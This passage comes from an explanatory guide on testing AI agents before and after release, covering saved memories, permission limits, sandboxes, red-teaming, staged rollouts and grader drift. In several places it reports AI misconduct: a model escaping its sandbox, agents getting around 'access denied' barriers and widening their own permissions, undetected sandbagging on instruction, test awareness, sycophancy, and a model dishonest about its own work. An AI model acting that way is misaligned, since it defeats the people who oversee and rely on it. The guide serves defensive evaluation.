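Length alone made little difference, but the extra instructions were not neutral filler because they added constraints. In the household test, Claude did better with them than it had at the start, which suggests that they may have made some models more careful. Claude's difference of five tasks in 100 could also be chance. The evidence is convincing mainly because the results moved in the same direction across so many models and tests.

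Zhao and colleagues think this happens because lessons from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Their annotators found that this explanation fitted most of the cases they read in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. But in the household test, 38.9 percent of Claude's switches happened because the lessons had corrected the format of its output. In those cases, the agent had previously been safe because it failed at the task, so some of the apparent loss of safety came from its improved ability.

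Giving an agent more lessons at a time made it less safe, even when each lesson was harmless. Storing examples of refusals limited the rise in attack success, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, attack success for one model rose from about 52 percent to over 55 percent, a small increase for such a long run, and never returned to its starting level. In the shorter runs, most of the decline in safety came early.

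### Removing the memory

The harmless lessons in that experiment came from the agents' own work. In real use, an agent's memory can also contain mistakes, bad advice and text from strangers. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. Most of the misleading entries were plausible but left out something important, such as a medical warning.

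The test had 108 questions on subjects such as health, money and privacy, and 83 tasks in which an agent's tools returned risky or irrelevant information. Each case ran for three rounds, and after each round the program saved the agent's response to memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

The average failure rate in the third round was 80.1 percent without this biased feedback and 87.8 percent with it. Both rates are high partly because the researchers designed every case to mislead, so neither is an estimate of how often ordinary agents fail.

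Removing the memory lowered failure rates in the first round of questions, from 67.0 percent to 27.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 85.2 percent to 50.5 percent for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. It made almost no difference in the tool tasks, where Qwen3-32B failed 77.1 percent of the time with memory and 78.3 percent without it. Xie and colleagues conclude that memory contributes substantially to the failures, but their figures support this only for the questions. In the tool tasks, the main problem seems to have been how the models ordinarily handle tool results.

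The runs without memory also raise doubts about the apparent decline from round to round. In the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's failure rate rose from 78.3 percent in the first round to 89.2 percent in the third even without memory, probably because the later tasks were harder. The comparison of runs with and without biased feedback avoids this problem because both used the same tasks. Third-round results were worse with the feedback than without it for all nine models on the questions and for eight of the nine in the tool tasks.

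A team that finds a bad memory can correct it without deleting everything. When the researchers gave the models a tool for correcting entries, along with web search for the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round failure rate on the questions fell to 19.0 percent. That is lower than its rate with no memory, although the web search may account for much of the improvement.

### How closely the experiments resemble products in use

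Laboratory agents that save their own strategies are most like coding assistants and personal agents with lasting memory. Many business agents are more restricted. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of companies and found that, in mid-2026, they mainly used agents internally for work that a person or program could check, or gave customers tightly limited agents that followed a handbook. An agent that only looks up answers in a handbook has fewer chances to develop a habit of giving refunds.

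The safety tests also used requests that most users never make. A company whose own staff use a coding agent may not care much how it responds to malware requests, unless an outsider can get instructions into the text the agent reads. The refund and deep-breathing examples matter more to that company, because an ordinary customer or employee could trigger the same behaviour.

Real products may have protections that the experiments left out, such as filters on what enters memory or a separate monitor. They also run for longer than the experiments, which covered only three rounds on 50 problems. A company may use an agent every day for months, and nobody can safely extrapolate the measured curves that far.

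None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. Better safety training may reduce the effect, but the results so far do not show that it eliminates it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven models on the browser tasks, yet the fixed set of lessons increased that rate by about 35 percent, almost exactly the same proportion as for GPT-4o. A team whose agent has a growing memory therefore has reason to doubt its refusal tests until it has measured the effect on that agent.

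### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a company tests a billing agent on Monday. The agent has an empty memory, looks up invoices through an outside supplier's tool and can give refunds of up to $100. On Wednesday the supplier updates the tool, which now returns comments that customers have typed. By Friday the agent has saved 200 lessons from its conversations with customers. The weights, the system prompt and the company's own code have not changed.

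| Monday's result | Status on Friday | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scan finds no known flaws in the company's code | Holds | The code is the same |
| The refund program rejects amounts over $100 | Holds | Unchanged code enforces the limit, whatever the model requests |
| The code's outside libraries have no reported vulnerabilities | Needs a new check | Someone may have reported one since Monday |
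| The invoice tool shows customers only their own invoices | In doubt | The supplier changed the tool |
| The agent refuses 495 of 500 harmful requests | In doubt | The model now receives saved lessons with each request |
| The agent gives refunds only when the rules allow them | In doubt | Some lessons may link refunds to satisfied customers |
| The agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices | In doubt | Both the memory and the tool's output changed, and customers can now write text that reaches the model |

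When the company repeats the refusal test on Friday, it has to test the agent with the memory that customers encounter, because switching the memory off would mostly reproduce Monday's conditions.

Testing can't cover every way a program might use the lessons stored in its memory. If the program picks three lessons for each request, 200 lessons can form 1,313,400 different sets. Checking the lessons one at a time would miss any problem that appears only when several are used together.

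A good result on Friday would also be weak evidence of how the agent behaved on Wednesday, when it had fewer lessons in memory and perhaps the old version of the tool. To investigate a customer's complaint about a refund from Wednesday afternoon, the company can recreate the agent as it was then only if it saved a copy of the agent's memory at the time and can still get the version of the tool that was running.

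## Controls to put in place before release

Before release, a team needs to set limits that the model cannot change and measure how the model behaves within them. The billing agent's $100 refund limit, for example, still held on Friday, while its refusal rate was in doubt. The usual steps follow in order.

| Step | What it settles | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Which harms the team has considered | A new tool, data source or neighbouring agent |
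| Permission limits | What the agent's account cannot do, whatever the model requests | Wider access, or a new tool that does the same thing another way |
| Isolation | Which machines and networks the agent can reach | A new connection, or a model able to break through the barrier |
| Tool and dependency checks | That one exact version passed | An update, or a newly reported vulnerability |
| Choice of training data | What the model never had a chance to learn | Further training, or a search tool that supplies the missing text |
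| Safety training | Nothing for good; it makes harmful behaviour rarer | Fine-tuning, new instructions, saved lessons |
| Attack testing | That certain attacks work and need a fix | Almost any change to the model or its input |
| Release decision | Why the team allowed this version | The next version |

### Threat modelling for an agent

An agent may treat anything it reads as an instruction, including an invoice, a web page or one of its own old notes. Text planted for this purpose is called a prompt injection. The team should go through everything the agent reads, ask who could have written it, and work out the worst thing the agent could do with its tools if it followed instructions in that text.

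An agent can cause harm without an attacker. The storage agent deleted the customer records because it had an outdated note and a delete tool. The threat model should therefore include any irreversible action the agent can take, even if no outsider can influence the agent.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes recording the result as an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules that must hold in every run, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. The paper's example is an agent that looks for money laundering. The agent may flag a transaction, file a report with the authorities or pass the case to a person, but it may not approve a loan or make a trade. One of its rules is never to tell customers that it has reported them. Independence has four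 levels, ranging from a person approving every action to the agent acting alone and reporting afterwards.

A program can enforce the list of permitted actions by rejecting everything else. The rule about what the model can tell customers is harder for a program to enforce, because a model can reveal a secret in many different wordings. The team has to train the model to follow that rule, test whether it does, and monitor it in use. Sorting the threat model this way shows early which risks will depend on the model's behaviour.

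### The fewest permissions the task needs

The billing agent should have only the access it needs for its job, a principle security engineers call least privilege. It should have its own account, not a copy of an employee's. The program around the model should fill in the customer's number from the log-in, so that the model cannot retrieve anyone else's invoices. The refund program should also limit the daily total, because with only a $100 limit per refund, the agent could still issue a thousand refunds totaling $100,000.

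A written instruction to the model is a much weaker control than a limit on what its account can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0 percent, which fell to 7.4 percent when OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask the user first. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But an agent whose account cannot make payments would have a rate of zero in any test, if the software enforcing the limit works.

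The agent must not be able to widen its own access. When OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra for its employees' programming work, it found that in rare cases the model used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated programs broader permissions than their task required. A team that lets an agent set up other programs should have a person or a separate program approve the access those programs get.

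Least privilege can't prevent misuse of a permission that the task needs. An agent that clears old files must be able to remove them, but the 30-day holding area makes a wrong removal reversible.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it does something unexpected. The team runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment that can connect only to the few systems the team has allowed. The billing agent, for example, might be able to contact only the invoice service and the refund program.

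Developers need isolation during their own tests too, because they often switch off other safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. In August 2026, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox. Agents taking a test of hacking skills had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to strengthen isolation and network controls. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

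A sandbox also needs monitoring to detect breaches. By November, OpenAI was training models without internet access and had monitoring that automatically stopped the work if a model reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff could also order research work to stop, which would end the model's output within 35 seconds.

Isolation still works if an agent learns bad habits, because it depends on the model's abilities rather than its intentions. In expert tests that OpenAI describes, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. A sandbox that contained last year's model may therefore not contain this one. Permission limits have the same weakness, since the programs that enforce them can have flaws. When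 a team moves to a more capable model, it should review its sandbox and its permission limits, even if the new model behaves better.

### Tools and dependencies

For each tool and library, the team records the exact version, scans it for known vulnerabilities and sets the system to accept only that version. The team also has to read the code, not only the description. It can't hold a tool to one version if an outside supplier runs that tool on its own computers.

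Tools can also fail for ordinary reasons that no test of the model would reveal. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to check new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It ran in shadow mode, which means it worked on cases but its decisions did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a faulty rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. A better model might well have missed the same two names. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that testing the model alone gives a limited view of a system with many parts.

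### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, users decide which later controls apply. They can delete the filters, turn off the monitoring and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the company can't recall their copies. The company therefore has to build any protections into the weights before release.

Safety training alone gives little protection against later fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid earlier methods for making open models resistant to tampering. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that these methods hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and they tested whether a developer could avoid teaching it to the model at all.

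The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model got unfiltered data. For others, the researchers removed text related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept the roughly 92 percent that contained fewer than two. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then decide which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42 percent of the main training data.

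The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless to know. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original question set, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

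O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology, an attack available to anyone who downloads them. The filtered models substantially resisted it through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods. They also kept their protection after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. By contrast, such harmless fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, so a customer could remove that protection by accident.

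Filtered models could still use the missing information when given a passage that contained it, much as an agent with a search tool could. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Ten thousand steps is also a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a short attack can run a longer one. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and answered factual questions, which is very different from helping someone make a weapon.

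Filtering training data seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for controlling how it behaves. Two other research groups filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because a model can be rude without having learned any particular fact, while a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents. Developers can use filtering to keep a model from learning about some dangerous subjects, but shouldn't expect it to prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

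### Safety training and attack testing

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and respect limits, and it can change behaviour a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to get around refusals and obtain help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote this test after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement did not come from training on it.

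These are a company's measurements of its own products, and even if they are accurate, the better model fails 19 percent of the time. Safety training is still valuable because it covers situations for which nobody has written a rule. But its effect can fade, and in the experiments with saved lessons, even harmless work weakened it.

In attack testing, often called red-teaming, specialists or other AI models try to make the system fail. They should start from the threat model, with a goal such as getting the billing agent to reveal another customer's invoice. They also need many attempts and the freedom to adapt, since a real attacker would have both. When an attack works, the team fixes the cause and keeps the attack as a permanent test.

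A model's measured resistance to attack depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside text, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of individual attacks. If each attempt independently had a 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time with 15 attempts and about 88 percent of the time with 1,000. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tested the model on a different set of 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but a company whose agent reads strangers' messages all day should still assume that some attack will eventually work. It can use permission limits to restrict how much that attack could achieve.

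### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

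| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the agent could still fail 300 times a day if it runs a million times a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. 300 failures may be acceptable if each is a slightly rude answer, but not if each deletes a customer's only records. Getting enough reassurance about deletion from testing alone would take millions of trials, while blocking it with a permission limit is much less work.

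The bound also assumes that the grader, human or automated, notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A team that runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 trials but has tested only 100 situations. For estimating the share of other situations that would cause trouble, n is closer to 100, so the bound is about 3 percent.

### How tests differ from real use

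More trials help only if they resemble the work the agent will do. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that tests before release give a narrow view because real users adapt to a system, find new uses for it and bring data the developers did not expect. A simulated office may have ten tidy folders, while a real one has thousands, some with misleading names and owners who left years ago.

Tests that cover every requirement are hard to write, even when the requirements themselves are written down. Tuan and Sanyal had language models write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and compared them with 125 requirements from regulations. The best method, which gave the model a structured description of the industry's rules, covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, so an agent could pass all of its scenarios without being tested on the rest. The most common alternative,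 inventing different types of customer, covered 33.1 percent. The difference between the structured method and just asking a model for scenarios was too small to be statistically convincing.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one test of whether models respect boundaries, but not on a related one. In the first test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted easier targets outside the assigned task, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the second test, which used "access denied" messages, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around 19 percent of the barriers. OpenAI cautions that the perfect result came from only two planted services and does not show that the model would respect every boundary.

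Models can also recognise tests. In 2026, developers found that their models sometimes reasoned about whether and how someone was grading or monitoring them, and OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits of its results for GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too favourable. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a manipulated test. Those cars ran cleanly when their software detected test conditions, so repeating the same laboratory test ten thousand times would have produced only clean results. The 3/n rule does not protect against this, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as outside it.

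A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this, the model went undetected. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI concluded that if a model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The experiment shows that the model can do this when instructed, not that it does so unprompted. Even so, a team should not base a release decision only on a test that found no dangerous ability.

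Making tests more like real work reduces these problems, because realistic tasks are harder to tell from real use than invented puzzles are. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra and counted the actions that a monitor flagged. GPT-6 Astra received about 53 percent fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and the company treats the result mainly as evidence about its internal use.

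### A release decision with a stated bar

A team should write down the test result it requires for release before it sees the scores. Vadlamani and colleagues describe strong commercial pressure to release quickly, and under that pressure people can easily find a reason to accept a disappointing score. The team should record the version being tested, the test cases, the required result and who can refuse the release.

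The bar can apply to the agent together with the people who check its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient's kidneys failed after a scan. The team sets a reliability target, uses one set of cases to find the cheapest rule for sending answers to a clinician, and then checks that rule on held-back cases. This check can catch a rule that happened to suit the first cases but does worse on new ones.

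Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent, a person had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. The amount of review needed depends on how well a system can pick out its own doubtful answers. A target of 76 percent would be low for real medical decisions, so the study is better evidence for the procedure than for using these agents in a hospital.

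Tuan and Sanyal suggest three verdicts: approved, conditional and rejected. For example, a conditional approval could allow the billing agent to propose refunds but require an employee to confirm them. The verdict applies to one version of the agent and expires when that version changes.

Some developers require stricter safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That classification required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the work for several weeks to build and test these safeguards, and released the model on 3 September 2026.

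On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than they were about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

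This is one decision, as described by OpenAI, which was under heavy public pressure over its agents' behaviour at the time. It still shows that tests before release can stop a commercially attractive product close to launch. The faults were of a kind that tests can detect, and comparison with the previous model revealed them. The previous model's results could not have replaced new tests, because less than four weeks after OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, the next version in the series was less honest and more likely to exceed its instructions.

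## Testing again each time the system changes

A company that updates its agent every week can't repeat months of release testing each time. But it can keep the test results from one approved version for comparison, decide in advance which changes require which tests, and release each new version to a few users first. It also needs some tests that run on a fixed schedule, because suppliers sometimes change their products without telling anyone.

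There is little research on how well such a routine works over many months. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) sorted 262 papers on checking agents by their main concern. Of these, 105 were about how agents behave on tasks, and only 14 were about whether evidence stays valid over time. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled experiments were common but evidence from sustained operation was more limited. Detailed accounts of two products, ChatGPT and an agent that interviews job applicants, help fill the gap.

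### A routine for each change

The team starts with a baseline, a record of how the approved version performed. For the billing agent, the baseline would contain the 500 harmful requests, the agent's response to each, the scores, the name of the person or program that assigned them, and a copy of the agent's memory at the time of the test.

The team then pins the version of each part, so the system keeps using that version until somebody changes the setting. This is easy for the system prompt and the company's own code. For a rented model, the team should choose a dated snapshot if the supplier offers one. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) points out that a fixed model name is not enough, because the supplier can change the model behind the name. For a tool that runs on a supplier's computers, the team can instead send the same few requests every day and compare the answers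 with saved ones.

Next, the team decides which events trigger which tests. It can work from its inventory of everything that might change. For the billing agent, the list might look like this.

| Event | What the team tests again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the old one | All behaviour; also the sandbox and permission limits if the model is more capable |
| A new system prompt | Refusals, known attacks and the most common tasks |
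| 100 new lessons in memory | Refusals and refund decisions, using a copy of the current memory |
| An update to the invoice tool | Whether customers see only their own invoices, and whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in them |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The threat model, then any tasks and attacks the change makes possible |
| A new kind of customer | New cases based on those customers' requests |
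| A new grader, human or AI | A sample of old responses, to compare the new grades with the old |
| Two weeks with none of these events | A fixed sample of all the tests |

The figures of 100 lessons and two weeks are only starting points. If the results hardly change between rounds, the team can test less often.

Most of these are regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. A model's answers vary, so a slightly lower score may be due to chance, and it helps to compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version refused 495 of the 500 harmful requests and the new one refuses 487. Nine requests that the old version refused now get through, and one that used to get through is now refused. If the versions were equally safe, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and nine or more would be for the worse only about 1.1 percent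 of the time. The team should therefore treat this as a real decline. For some failures, such as showing a customer someone else's invoice, a single new case should be enough to stop the release.

The team should compare each version with the original baseline as well as with the previous version. A loss of 0.3 percentage points per release is too small to notice in 500 cases, but after ten releases it would lower a refusal rate from 99 percent to 96 percent.

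If the tests go well, the team gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of customers and keeps the rest on the old one. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this with a research agent that ran long tasks. An update could have interrupted agents mid-task, so the company ran both versions at once and gradually moved traffic to the new one. Running both also lets a team compare them in live use and quickly return to the old version.

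The team then widens the release, perhaps from 1 percent of customers to 10 percent and then to everyone, or rolls it back. It should decide beforehand which results would trigger a rollback. Restoring the old model may not be enough, because it will read any lessons the new version saved. The team therefore also needs a copy of the memory from just before the release. Restoring that copy deletes anything useful the agent has learned since, and the rollback does not recover refunds the agent has already paid.

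### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose a company has a million conversations a day and gives a new version to 1 percent of its users, so that the new version handles 10,000 conversations a day. The old version handles the other 990,000, so the company knows its failure rate quite precisely. Let p be that rate and d the increase in the new version. After n conversations, the company expects n × d extra failures. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is √(n × p × (1 − p)). The increase therefore stands out by

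d × √n / √(p × (1 − p)) standard deviations.

If failures rise from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the company expects 150 a day instead of 100. The standard deviation is about 10, so the increase on the first day is about five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. The same proportional increase in a rarer failure takes much longer to detect.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Failures a day, old and new rates | Days to reach five standard deviations |
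|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 100 and 150 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 10 and 15 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 1 and 1.5 | 100 |

A company that can't wait 100 days could accept a result of two standard deviations, which takes about 16 days. But if it tracks 40 measures, about one of them will rise that far by chance. It could also give the new version to 10 percent of users and reach five standard deviations in ten days, but that would expose ten times as many people.

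If the company's graders read only 100 of the 10,000 conversations each day, even the rise from 1 percent to 1.5 percent takes 100 days to detect. For rare and serious failures, a team usually learns more from test cases that make the failure likely than from waiting for it to occur in ordinary use.

A small release limits the damage from failures even when it is too small to detect them. If the failure rate rises from 0.01 to 0.015 percent, a 1 percent release causes about 50 extra failures in 100 days, while a full release would cause 50 every day.

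### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it, and the results looked good, so a shortage of test users did not cause the failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

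The update involved reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model write answers, rates them with several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

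OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions instead of live users, generally looked good. The company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, based on their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

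Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Sycophancy was not on their list of checks, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable metrics, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

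A bigger A/B test would probably have made things worse. The model had been trained partly to improve user ratings, so testing it on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. This part of the case supports the rule that a staged release catches only what the team measures. But a team can also notice problems it doesn't measure if people read real conversations and someone takes their doubts seriously. The testers had sensed a problem without any measure of it, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the full release, still without a test for sycophancy.

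In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) concluded that the biggest mistake was following automated tests and A/B tests over the expert testers' doubts. This is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how many good releases a stricter rule would have delayed.

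OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. Because it had not announced this update in advance, it also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In September 2026 it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over dishonesty, which is consistent with its promise to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

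Zhang and Esposito report a similar gap between scores and impressions in their study of Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. In the summer of 2026, reviewers watched recordings of a version that micro1 was testing before release. Their average rating for overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while scores on the nine-part technical checklist barely changed. The fault never reached the released version, though the records don't show whether the reviews were the reason. A review form that covers only known faults should also include a question about the overall impression.

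### When the graders change

In the released version of Zara, the agent improved but its scores stayed flat. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches, between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. A second reviewer then joined and scored about half of each later batch.

The new reviewer was much stricter, scoring the same batches an average of 0.79 standard deviations lower, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, which left out most of the improvement. The rise was 0.48 after Zhang and Esposito corrected for who had done the scoring.

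Zhang and Esposito also found an increase when they looked only at the original reviewer's scores, so the improvement does not depend on the correction. Her standards could have drifted over the months, but applicants' support tickets provide separate evidence of improvement. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to those about other technical problems.

The new reviewer was far harsher about delays before the agent spoke, but the two reviewers nearly agreed on whether the video had frozen. He was also less likely to report a critical failure, such as a dropped session, so a single adjustment for strictness would not have solved the problem. Reviewers differ most when they have to judge how bad something is, so a team can reduce the problem by asking them whether a particular event happened.

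Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer across all batches and giving some recordings to two reviewers, so the team can measure how the reviewers' standards differ. When an AI model does the grading, a new version of the model is in effect a new reviewer, so the team should have it grade some old responses before comparing its scores with earlier ones.

After micro1 released a large update on 12 April, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may explain some of these failures. Still, a team that looked only at the overall score would have expanded the release without investigating them.

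### Changes that nobody announced

Zara's largest single improvement, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded release. Zhang and Esposito could not identify the cause. Someone at micro1 may have changed a setting outside the code records, or the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name. The mix of applicants had also changed, with software jobs rising from 17 percent of interviews in March to 27 percent in May. A team that tests only after recorded releases would miss a similar decline.

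Scheduled tests can find such changes. To estimate how quickly a result goes out of date, Zhang and Esposito measured the movement that micro1's records did not explain, and found a standard deviation of 0.086 per week. Random movements partly cancel out, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of time. After five weeks without a test, it is 0.086 × √5, or about 0.19. The small uncertainty in the last test brings it to 0.20, the same size as the effect of the April update, so by about then micro1 could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

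The five-week estimate comes from only 14 batches, and the plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement came in a few jumps, so a result could go out of date overnight or last for months. The estimate is also specific to Zara, so each team has to make its own for its system. A team that pins every part should see less unexplained movement.

The best interval between tests depends on money too. Let c be the cost of one round of tests, and let g be the amount by which the weekly loss from relying on old results grows with each week since the last test. If the team tests every h weeks, it spends c/h per week on testing and loses g × h/2 per week on average. The total is lowest when

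h = √(2c/g)

This simplifies the rule that Zhang and Esposito derive. If a round costs $2,000 and g is $250, the team should test every four weeks. If automation cuts the cost of a round to $125, the team should test every week. Estimating g is the hard part, and Zhang and Esposito lacked the cost figures to calculate the best interval for Zara.

More frequent tests are useful only if the team can act on the results. The reviewers produced findings about every two weeks, but micro1 updated the released version only three times in five months. Critical failures kept rising for weeks after the April update, then fell. In such a case, faster repairs or a rollback may help more than another round of tests.

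### When a change needs fresh approval

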